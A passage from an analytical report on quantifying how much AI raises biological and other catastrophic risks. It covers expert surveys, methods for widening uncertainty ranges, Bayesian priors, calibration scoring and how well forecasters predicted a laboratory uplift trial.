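Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) then gave their own estimates. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on the task. The ranges in the table are 90% ranges.

| Source of estimate | Annual risk without AI help | Annual risk with AI help | Increase in central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | About sevenfold |
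| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | Sixfold |
| The six subject experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | Threefold |

The rise from 0.1% to 0.6% therefore comes from the reviewers' median estimates, and the subject experts' medians imply only a threefold rise. Anyone who quotes "sixfold" should give the ranges too. The ranges overlap heavily, but, as with the virus success rates, a reviewer who gave a high figure for one estimate probably gave a high figure for the other, so the increase is likely to be less uncertain than the overlap suggests.

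The reviewers' combined ranges also leave out some disagreement. Each runs from the median of the reviewers' low ends to the median of their high ends. For several factors, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Pooling their distributions, as SaferAI did, would probably have produced wider ranges.

Taking separate medians can also produce odd combinations. Among the subject experts, the median risk of an epidemic tripled, but the median number of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. A different expert may have given the middle answer to each question, so it's possible that no expert believed both.

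The reviewers read Righetti's draft, including his estimates and reasoning, before they answered. This helped them understand the model, but it probably also pulled their answers towards his, as he acknowledges. The agreement between their medians and his therefore supports the model less than it would have if they had answered before reading the draft.

The reviewers' uncertainty grew with each step of the estimate. Their median range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people capable of making a virus, about 100 for the risk of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths. A trial that measured graduates' laboratory skills perfectly would reduce the uncertainty in only one step.

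### The 2025 biorisk forecasting study

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute asked them for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

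These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's, which cover only individuals or very small groups and count any epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The two studies also don't independently confirm each other, because Righetti used the institute's survey to help set several of his factors and chose his five superforecasters from its participants.

The institute's summary gives medians but no figures for how much the experts disagreed. The 95% confidence intervals in its charts show only how much the median might change with a different group of experts. For 46 answers sorted by size, such an interval typically runs from about the 16th to the 31st, so around 30 of the 46 experts could have given answers outside it. Using that interval as the range for the risk would leave out most of the disagreement.

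The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may not be due only to AI doing well on the test. An expert told to imagine that AI has passed it may also imagine that AI is better at many other things. The median for a different condition, in which AI allows half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, was only 1.25%. One would expect that condition to produce the higher risk estimate, because making the virus is much closer to an actual attack than a test score is. The difference of a quarter of a percentage point may not be meaningful, but it is a reason not to treat such medians as precise.

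Most participants had expected AI to meet the test condition only after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team. An expert who stood by the original answers would then have had to treat 1.5%, rather than 0.3%, as the current estimate.

The institute also asked experts how much safeguards would reduce the risk if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert thought the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their models resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This reduction of 0.85 percentage points would be 89% of the uplift (the 0.95 points above the 0.3% baseline) and 68% of the total risk.

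As with the virus filter, this share depends on the baseline. It would be 81% with a baseline of 0.2% and 100% with a baseline of 0.4%. Screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so part of the fall may not be a reduction in uplift. It is fair to say that the median expert expected the two safeguards together to remove most of the added risk, but the survey does not support a figure as precise as 89%.

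## Making the range wider where the evidence is weaker

The laboratory trial of novices gave a pooled estimate of 1.4-fold uplift for a typical further task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. An analyst applying this estimate to hostile novices with newer models needs to widen the range, not just add the words "low confidence". This requires judging how many times too high or too low the estimate could be in the new setting, and combining that uncertainty with the original interval.

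### From a grade to a width

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and the panel lowers the rating for problems such as indirectness and imprecision. Indirectness means the people, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those the panel is asking about. Imprecision means the interval is too wide to settle the question. The laboratory trial would probably lose one level for imprecision and one or two for indirectness, leaving it at low or very low.

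A GRADE rating indicates how far to trust the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 but doesn't change the interval. An analyst who widens the interval based on the rating has to avoid counting imprecision twice, because the interval already reflects the small number of participants. Only the indirectness of the evidence and any bias within the trial should add width.

Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, uses grades of data quality to set the width of ranges. Its practitioners often have to borrow data, for example by using South Africa's electricity mix for a factory in Nigeria. The guidelines of ecoinvent, a database of such figures, therefore include a "pedigree matrix" for scoring each figure from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on five characteristics. Each score adds a fixed variance (the square of the standard deviation) on a logarithmic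 scale. The variance is then converted into the factor by which the figure could be too high or too low, with 95% confidence.

| Characteristic | Variance added by the worst score | Equivalent factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Completeness | 0.008 | 1.2 |
| Match in time | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Match in place | 0.002 | 1.1 |
| Match in technology | 0.12 | 2.0 |
| All five together | 0.21 | 2.5 |

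ecoinvent's worst score for technology applies to data from a laboratory-scale process or a different technology, which fairly describes a trial where volunteers do harmless tasks in place of an attack. But even the worst score on every criterion adds only a factor of 2.5, because ecoinvent's experts chose these values for quantities such as electricity use. Uplift analysts can use the same arithmetic, but they have no reason to think the same values suit attackers.

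The matrix once had a sixth characteristic, sample size. *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent* (Ciroth, Muller and colleagues, 2013) explains that ecoinvent dropped it because the basic uncertainty of each figure already includes the effect of sample size. Keeping it would have counted that effect twice, and an analyst could make the same mistake with imprecision in GRADE.

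### Judging each study's biases separately

A fixed table gives every study with the same score the same extra width. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) instead asked assessors to judge each bias in each study. Their example was an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to prevent an immune reaction that can harm later babies. The UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence had found 11 relevant studies but relied mainly on the two closest to its own question. Turner and colleagues used eight, only one of them a randomised trial.

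They first wrote down the exact policy question, then described an idealised version of each study, carried out without flaws. They treated differences between the real study and the idealised one as problems of rigour, such as comparing women treated in different years, and differences between the idealised study and the policy question as problems of relevance, such as a different dose. For each problem, four assessors separately marked a range for the false effect it might produce. They used 67% ranges, set so that the truth was twice as likely to be inside as outside, because people tend to judge moderate ranges better than very wide ones.

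Before the adjustment, the combined odds ratio was 0.28, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.46. Afterwards it was 0.25, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.56. The variance had almost tripled, but the treatment still clearly worked. The largest study, which had looked very precise, changed the most. Adjusting for only some of its biases cut its weight of evidence, measured in equivalent cases, to about a quarter of the original.

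Turner and colleagues' categories of relevance also suit the laboratory trial. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the differences in people and in tasks each change the uplift ratio by at most a factor of 1.3 either way, and that the difference in models changes it by at most a factor of 1.8. If these errors are unrelated, they combine to a factor of 2.0, not the 3.0 that comes from multiplying them.

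### Working the sum on a log scale

Uplift ratios multiply, so an estimate that is double the true value is as wrong as one that is half of it. On a log scale the two errors are the same size, and unrelated errors are simple to combine.

1. **Take natural logarithms of the ends of the interval.** For 0.74 and 2.62, these are −0.30 and 0.96. The midpoint is 0.33, which converts back to 1.4, and each end is 0.63 from it.
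2. **Take the logarithm of the transfer factor.** For a factor of 2, it is 0.69.
3. **Square both distances, add them and take the square root.** √(0.63² + 0.69²) is 0.94.
4. **Go that distance either side of the midpoint and convert back.** The new range is about 0.5 to 3.6.

The table shows the result for factors of 2 and 5, treating the errors as bell-shaped on the log scale.

| Transfer factor | 95% range | Median | Mean | Chance of any uplift | Chance of more than threefold |
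|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74–2.62 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 85% | 1% |
| 2 either way | 0.5–3.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 76% | 5% |
| 5 either way | 0.25–7.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 65% | 19% |

The transfer factor must have the same confidence level as the interval. If the assessor's "factor of 2" were a 67% range like those in Turner and colleagues' study, the equivalent 95% factor would be almost 4, and the resulting range would be about 0.3 to 6.2.

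Sometimes the assessor also knows which way the error probably goes, which a symmetrical factor would leave out. Newer models are usually more capable, so the assessor might think the true ratio is between 0.9 and 2 times the trial's. The centre of that range on a log scale is 1.34, which moves the estimate from 1.4 to about 1.9, with a range of 0.9 to 3.9.

### Why widening raises expected harm

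The median in the table stays at 1.4 while the mean rises from 1.5 to 2.1, because the distribution is lognormal. It is bell-shaped on a log scale but has a long upper tail on an ordinary one. Dividing 1.4 by 5 lowers it by about 1.1, while multiplying it by 5 raises it by 5.6, so widening the range by the same factor in both directions raises the mean. ecoinvent's *Uncertainties* page notes that the most likely value moves the other way. With a factor of 5, it is only about 0.6, so the headline figure for the same distribution could be 0.6, 1.4 or 2.1, depending on whether it is the most likely value, the median or the mean.

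Expected harm depends on the mean. If 100 attempts a year would succeed without AI, the expected number of extra successes is 47 with the trial's own interval, 56 with a factor of 2, and 105 with a factor of 5. Going from the trial's interval to a factor of 5 more than doubles the expected number of extra successes, even though it reflects no new evidence about AI and lowers the chance that AI helps at all from 85% to 65%.

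Part of this increase is justified, since an analyst who can't rule out a sevenfold uplift should take it into account. But it also depends on the shape of the upper tail, for which there is hardly any evidence. The lognormal has no upper limit, but if a third of novices already succeed without AI, uplift can't exceed threefold, and nearly a fifth of the widest distribution lies above that.

Ecoinvent calculates its published results mainly from medians, because it considers them more reliable than means from roughly estimated distributions. This makes sense for the footprint of a typical product, but less so for a catastrophic risk, where the unlikely high values may account for most of the harm.

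An analyst could instead widen the range while keeping the mean at 1.5. With a factor of 5, the median would then fall to about 1.0, which implies an even chance that AI gives no uplift. Keeping the median fixed is right if the trial's figure is as likely to be too low as too high. The report should state whether the analyst held the mean or the median constant.

### Four domains with different evidence

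The factors in this table are illustrative judgements, meant to show how the method responds to the quality of the evidence.

| Domain | Best available evidence | Illustrative transfer factor |
|---|---|---|
| Software work | Randomised trials on developers' real tasks | 1.5 |
| Novice biology | One fairly large laboratory trial, plus tests of models | 2 for similar laboratory work, 5 for an attack |
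| Attacks by states | Expert judgement | 10, mostly upwards |
| Effect of a law | Tests of safeguards and expert surveys | None: use separate scenarios |

In software, repeated trials give some idea of how much results vary. The ratio of output per hour with AI to output per hour without it was 0.84 in METR's early 2025 trial and 1.22 among returning developers in the later one. The second ratio is 1.45 times the first, although some of the gap is due to chance and to changes in which developers and tasks METR could test. Allowing for further uncertainty of a factor of 1.5 widens the later result's range from 0.92–1.61 to about 0.7–2.0. METR thinks missing tasks made that result too low, so the centre of the range should probably be higher too.

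In biology, the computer-based study of novices found a 3.4-fold rise in accuracy, while the laboratory trial's figure for a typical task was 1.4-fold. A range based only on the first result would have had to extend by a factor of at least 2.4 to include the second. Nobody has measured how much uplift changes between the laboratory and a real attack, so no similar comparison supports the factor of 5.

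SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks theoretical arguments as the lowest form of evidence, followed by tests of models on a computer, then laboratory trials, with real incidents at the top. But a higher rank doesn't guarantee a narrower range. A good laboratory trial of complete novices may provide little evidence about people who could nearly make a weapon already, whom the paper's author expects to be the first offenders.

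SecureBio also suggests a way to reduce the extra width that comes from relying on trials of old models. Researchers could record where a model's advice failed trial participants, then build computer tests of those points. If a newer model passes them, an analyst has some reason to raise the estimate without repeating a trial that costs millions of dollars. Researchers would still need to check how well test scores predict success in the laboratory.

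For attacks by states, the novice trial is a poor starting point, because a state can already employ specialists. The estimate has to come from experts, whose ranges may already include some doubt about transfer. SaferAI's scenario for espionage by capable states relied on simulated experts, who in another scenario sometimes put the increase in risk more than ten times lower than human experts did. This supports raising the top of the range by a factor of about 10. There is less reason to lower the bottom as much, since a specialist team can ignore bad advice, though defenders' use of AI could reduce the team's chances of success.

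The method doesn't suit the effect of a law, because that effect may be zero, and multiplying a positive number by a positive factor never gives zero. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer in the earlier example would have kept the filter, which removes 3 percentage points, even without the law requiring it. The law then has a 40% chance of removing nothing and a 60% chance of removing 3 points, which averages 1.8 points. A lognormal range around 1.8 would put most of its probability on values that fit neither scenario. Muller, Lesage and colleagues (2016), in *The application of the pedigree approach to the distributions foreseen in ecoinvent*, count the automatic use of lognormal distributions as a weakness of the older method. For a law, it is better to give each scenario its own probability and range.

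### A narrow range from an input held constant

A range reflects uncertainty only in the assumptions the analyst varied. Kwa's July 2026 note on Anthropic shows how much this can matter. In his simplest model, the eightfold rise in merged code multiplies a researcher's total output by 8^s, where s is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If s is 50%, total output is multiplied by √8, or about 2.83.

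He then varied how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other research work, such as planning experiments. Researcher uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for total code to rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a speedup of about 5 times is enough. By coincidence, the two effects nearly cancel when code output rises about eightfold.

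The range of 2.75 to 2.91 is narrow, but Kwa held coding's share of time at 50% throughout. He chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. In his simplest model, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3, a range about 15 times as wide.

AI may also write longer code to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (a 95% interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which cuts the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In a version of his model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, researcher uplift is then 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code output rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level after AI was already writing most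 of the code. Combining the whole wordiness interval with shares of 30% to 70% in the simplest model gives 1.4 to 3.7. Other uncertainties could raise the estimate. For example, if AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would become 3.22.

Kwa converts this into total progress, which also depends on computing power, using Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that progress rises with researcher speed to the power of 0.55. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast, total progress is then 1.77 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress. But the wider range of 1.9 to 4.3 for researcher speed gives a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for total progress, which includes the threshold. A coding share of about 61% would be enough to reach it, even with the exponent fixed at 0.55.

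Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, accepts that a doubling of output is plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single measure. Rush suggests that the real increase in code might be only about 2.5-fold after allowing for wordiness and code of very little value. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa lists these weaknesses himself and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate of uplift, so quoting 2.75–2.91 as his full uncertainty would be a mistake.

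### Are the widths arbitrary?

Choosing a transfer factor takes judgement, and so does leaving it out, which is the same as setting it to exactly 1. It still matters whether different people would choose similar widths. Turner and colleagues' four assessors produced adjusted odds ratios between 0.25 and 0.31, all favouring the treatment. However, the assessors had written the paper together and discussed the studies beforehand.

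Villner and Bottai (2025) warn in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* that an adjustment based on expert opinion passes on any errors the experts make. As a partial remedy, they describe repeating the calculation with a set of plausible quality weights and reporting the lowest and highest results. Printing the uplift range for factors of both 2 and 5 does much the same.

Data can replace some of the judgement. Ciroth and colleagues grouped environmental data by quality score, measured the spread in each group and compared it with the spread in the best group. ecoinvent reported that early results from this project suggested its expert-chosen values for reliability and technology might be too low. The new values also have weaknesses. The one for completeness comes from a single study of yogurt cups, according to PRé Sustainability's *Improved pedigree matrix approach for ecoinvent*.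 Uplift research has too few comparable trials for this method, though it could start with the gaps between METR's trials and between the two biology studies.

Rules can also limit how far an analyst tilts the result. GHG Protocol's *Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, a guide for companies that calculate their products' emissions, tells them to use the lowest score when information is missing and to disclose every score. Under a similar rule, a developer that didn't record its participants' backgrounds would get a wider range. Assessors should also set the transfer factor before they see the trial's result, as Turner and colleagues recommend for judgements of relevance. Otherwise, a developer could widen the range around an unwelcome result until it seemed inconclusive.

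### Do very wide ranges say anything?

A range of 0.25 to 7.8 means AI could cut success to a quarter or raise it almost eightfold, but it still leaves only about a 1% chance of a more than tenfold uplift. The range also helps in choosing research. With a transfer factor of 5, even an infinitely large repeat of the same trial would narrow it only to about 0.28–7.0, because almost all the remaining doubt is about transfer. With a factor of 2, such a repeat would narrow the range from 0.5–3.6 to 0.7–2.8. An organisation that believes the factor is 5 should therefore fund trials with different participants, newer models or more realistic tasks before paying for more volunteers.

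### Pulling weak evidence toward a prior

A more serious objection is that widening the range doesn't move the estimate itself, however weak the evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that we should move a weak estimate toward a prior, meaning what we would have believed without it. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer at the site's average of 3.66, so a beer with three 5-star reviews would score about 4.0.

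When the prior and the new evidence both have bell-shaped distributions, the adjusted estimate is their average, with each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. Analysts can apply this method to the uplift ratio on a log scale. Before seeing the trial, one analyst below expects no uplift and another expects a doubling, which is close to what the trial's researchers expected. Each is 95% sure that the true ratio is within a factor of 2 of the one they expect.

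| Transfer factor | Median without a prior | Median if the prior is no uplift | Median if the prior is twofold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 either way | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 either way | 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.9 |

With a prior, widening the range lowers the first analyst's expected harm, because the mean falls from 1.2 to 1.1. Without one, the mean rises from 1.5 to 2.1. Karnofsky is right that using a prior is more coherent than widening alone. Otherwise the calculation treats a fivefold rise and a fivefold fall from the trial's result as equally believable, which few people would accept for every kind of attack.

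But with a factor of 5, the two analysts disagree almost as much after seeing the same trial as they did before it. The first analyst's adjusted range is about 0.55 to 2.0, hardly different from the prior range of 0.5 to 2. It is much narrower than 0.25 to 7.8 almost entirely because of the prior.

Karnofsky acknowledges that priors are hard to justify. BeerAdvocate had no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews, and he believed that an earlier change to that number had dramatically altered its rankings. With charities, it is also unclear which average to use, such as that of similar programmes or that of all charities. The same problem applies to uplift, since AI could be compared with search engines, earlier AI models or laboratory training. Karnofsky concludes that people can rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula, and he relies partly on intuition.

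Karnofsky's adjustment is most useful against extreme claims with little evidence. Suppose someone claims an effect of 10 standard deviations of the prior, but the error in the claim is also 10. The adjusted estimate is only about 0.1. For a claim of 100 with an error of 100, it is about 0.01. A regulator that compares many threats and acts on the largest estimate faces a related problem, because the largest estimate is often one that happened to err on the high side. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) lists Karnofsky's adjustment among the proposed remedies for this problem.

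A prior of "no uplift" is less cautious in safety policy than a prior of "no effect" is in charity, because a developer that is too sceptical may release a dangerous model, while a donor who is too sceptical misses a good programme. SecureBio makes a similar point about model tests, where wrongly ruling out a danger does far more harm than a false alarm. The prior therefore needs its own evidence, and an analyst should publish both the prior and the range that the trial and transfer factor give without it. Readers need that second range because, as GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues, people should hesitate more to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an estimate, even if the adjusted figure is the same.

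## Testing whether stated ranges contain the truth

Testing an analyst's calibration requires many ranges on questions whose answers later become known. Coverage is the share of those ranges that contain the answer. Over a long record, 90% ranges should have about 90% coverage, but few analysts have a record that long.

### How many ranges a test needs

Suppose an analyst gives ten 90% ranges on unrelated questions. The table shows how often the analyst would do badly if calibrated, and how often if overconfident, with ranges that contain the truth only 70% or 50% of the time in the long run.

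| Ranges containing the truth, out of 10 | Calibrated analyst | Analyst with 70% coverage | Analyst with 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 35% | 83% |
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 62% | 95% |
| 8 or fewer | 26% | 85% | 99% |

Six or fewer hits out of ten would be strong evidence that the ranges are too narrow, but eight would not, since a calibrated analyst gets eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. A ten-question test can also miss a real problem, because the analyst with 70% coverage still gets seven or more hits about two-thirds of the time. With 100 questions, a calibrated analyst would get 80 or fewer hits only about 0.2% of the time.

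This assumes that the questions are unrelated. If the ten ranges are for ten tasks in one laboratory trial, and the novices turn out to be clumsier than expected, all ten ranges may miss the true values for the same reason, which would make the record closer to one test than to ten.

It also has to be clear whether a range is for the result of a trial or for the underlying rate among all similar people. In the laboratory trial of novices, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, but the rate among all similar novices could plausibly be from 1% to 13%. Even someone who knew that the underlying rate was exactly 7% should give a 90% range of about 3% to 12% for the result in a group of that size.

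### The interval score

An analyst could get a coverage of exactly 90% without knowing anything, by giving nine ranges of 0% to 100% and a tenth that is certain to miss. A fair test therefore has to take width into account. The interval score does this by adding a penalty for any miss to the width of the range:

**Score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance from the range to the truth**

The distance is zero if the truth is inside the range, and α is the probability the analyst assigns to the truth being outside it. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Lower scores are better.

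| 90% range for a success rate | Score if the truth is 5.2% | Score if the truth is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 10 + 20 × 14.8 = 306 | 10 |
| 0% to 40% | 40 | 40 |

The narrow range does much worse if the truth is 5.2% and somewhat better if it is 25%. An analyst who thought these were the only two possibilities should give the narrow range only if they were at least 90% sure the truth was 25%.

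The multiplier makes an honest range worthwhile. Lowering the bottom of a range by 1 point adds 1 to the width but cuts the penalty by 20 if the truth is lower still. This helps on average when the analyst sees more than a 1 in 20 chance that the truth is below the range. The same reasoning applies at the top, so the best range leaves a 5% chance that the truth is below it and a 5% chance that the truth is above it.

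However, scores depend on the unit. Suppose an analyst puts the annual risk of a catastrophe between 0.01% and 0.2%, and the true figure is 0.6%. In percentage points this range scores about 8, which looks much better than the 40 for a success rate of 0% to 40%, even though the true risk is three times the analyst's upper bound. Small risks and ratios are better scored on a log scale.

### How often people's ranges miss

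Most of the evidence comes from general-knowledge questions, such as the length of the Nile. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites several studies in which people's 90% ranges contained the answer less than half the time. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. The two findings are consistent if errors follow a bell curve, because a 90% range that narrow would then contain the truth about 49% of the time.

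Overprecision means stating ranges that are too narrow, which is different from guessing too high. In an experiment by Moore and Healy, 82 people took 18 short quizzes and gave a probability for each score they might get. On average, they overestimated their scores by 0.79 points out of 10 on hard quizzes but underestimated them by 0.22 on easy ones. Overprecision seems to be more persistent. Moore and Healy note that some ways of asking for a range reduce overprecision, but that none make people's ranges too wide.

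Experts' ranges do not seem to contain the truth more often than other people's. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges about both the industry and the university. On their own subject, people gave ranges that were better centred, which raised the hit rate, but also narrower, which lowered it by about as much. Experts' ranges would still tend to get better interval scores, because they were closer to the truth and narrower for the same number of misses. Policymakers therefore have good reason to ask experts, but no reason to trust an expert's stated 90% confidence more than anyone else's.

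In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that these experiments exaggerate the problem. They point to a study in which people's 80% ranges contained the truth only 39% of the time when they gave the whole range at once, but 57% of the time, still well below 80%, when they gave each end separately. They also argue that people sensibly give up some accuracy to be informative. For example, someone who says they will arrive for dinner at "5:30ish" is more helpful than someone who says between 5 and 8. This is a fair account of ordinary conversation, but a reader of the post objected that people should widen their ranges when a researcher specifically asks for 90%. The objection seems even stronger for safety policy, where someone may put the 90% straight into a calculation.

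### What improves coverage

Experts' ranges contain the truth more often when the experts are asked for a range first and then for their confidence in it, as in the IDEA protocol. In a study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, 80% ranges obtained this way contained the true value 68% of the time. The shortfall was 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points, but the researchers considered the result a substantial improvement on earlier work.

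Haran, in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, went further and stopped asking for the ends of the range altogether. His method divides all possible values into intervals and asks for the probability of each. For novices' success rate with AI, a forecaster might answer as follows:

| Success rate | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0–5% | 5% |
| 5–10% | 15% |
| 10–20% | 30% |
| 20–30% | 25% |
| 30–40% | 15% |
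| 40–60% | 8% |
| Over 60% | 2% |

Leaving out 5% of the probability at each end gives a 90% range of about 5% to 53%. The forecaster has to consider every interval, including those far from the one they think most likely. Haran found that the method reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it.

An analyst could instead adjust the ranges after experts state them. If past ranges were 40% as wide as they should have been, the analyst could multiply the width of new ones by 2.5. The psychologist Jon Baron, in a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction works consistently, because the problem is psychological. The right multiplier would differ between people, subjects and ways of asking. A correction based on an expert's own record on similar questions is more defensible than a standard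 one.

In calibration training, people usually give ranges for many questions with known answers, see how many ranges missed, and try again. This can teach them how wide a 90% range has to be on questions like those in the exercise, but not how far a laboratory result might be from the success rate of real attackers. Feedback also may not correct other kinds of overconfidence. Moore and Healy's participants learned their scores after every quiz, but their average tendency to overestimate or underestimate themselves did not change significantly over the 18 rounds.

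The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who are better calibrated. Experts first give ranges for questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert's weight then depends on a calibration score (how plausible the expert's answers would be if the stated probabilities were right) multiplied by a measure of how informative the ranges are. Experts with very poor calibration may get no weight.

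A simplified version of this method counts only hits, the ranges that contain the true answer. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get that many hits or fewer. For ten 90% ranges, the score is 65% with nine hits, 7% with seven and 0.2% with five. An expert with five hits would rightly have almost no influence. But an expert with nine would score about nine times as high as one with seven, a difference that could easily be luck. The test questions also need to resemble the policy question, and for uplift the closest available ones are probably about the results of trials.

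### Forecasts of the uplift trial

The trial of 153 novices gave an unusual chance to test forecasts of uplift itself. Before its results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The last two columns are calculated from those medians, so they may differ from the uplift a typical forecaster expected.

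| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| **Trial result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** | **0.8** |

The overall forecast for novices without AI was not clearly wrong. If the underlying rate had been 12%, a group of 76 would have had five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. But if the rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been only about 0.4%.

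Superforecasters came closest to novices' actual success rates both with and without AI, and virologists were furthest away. But when uplift is measured as a ratio, the virologists' medians imply the smallest error, because they greatly overestimated both rates. The trial's interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the ratios implied by all three groups' forecasts. When uplift is measured as a difference, all three forecasts are above the trial's interval of −9 to +6 percentage points.

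The gaps between groups of forecasters are also uncertain. None of the four comparisons that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The closest to significance compared virologists with everyone else on the success rate with AI (p = 0.065). These tests compare averages, so a few extreme forecasts could have hidden a real gap between typical members of each group. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the same forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. This is some evidence for the order, but there is still a fair chance that it would change with other forecasters.

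A larger test found no such gap. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, 169 people made forecasts, including on 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. More direct evidence may come from a trial listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results. Its researchers were testing whether reviewers who know a biomedical subject well predict project outcomes better than reviewers in the same field who know it less well.

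None of this shows whether the uplift forecasters' ranges were wide enough. A forecaster who estimated 27% with a 90% range of 3% to 60% was wrong about the most likely result but allowed for the actual one, whereas a range of 20% to 35% would have excluded it. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts in a form that would show the difference and scored them on 12 questions with known answers, but their report gives neither the ranges nor their coverage. Publishing each person's ranges would let others calculate both coverage and interval scores. Because the results come from one trial, even 77 sets of ranges would be better evidence of how surprised people were this time than of how well calibrated they are in general.

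### From trial results to policy estimates

A good record of predicting trial results covers only the laboratory part of a policy estimate, and the survey suggests that this considerably limits the record's value. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 forecasters who scored best on the 12 questions had a median of 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers still differed by a factor of more than 70.

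Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, but participants had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about outbreaks.

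Repeating the trial would at least test the same forecasters again. In the second survey, their median forecast for novices with AI was a 7% success rate if the trial were repeated with new models in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Conditional forecasts

When nobody can run a trial, researchers often ask for the probability of an event under two conditions, for example with and without a law that requires filters on AI models. Only one condition will occur, so researchers can check at most one of the forecasts and can never check the difference between them.

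That difference may also not measure the law's effect. Suppose the threat of attacks is equally likely to be high or low. Governments pass the law 80% of the time if the threat is high and 20% of the time if it is low. The law halves the risk of an attack at either threat level.

| Threat | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 1% |
| Low | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Forecast that allows for when the law passes | 0.56% | 0.82% |

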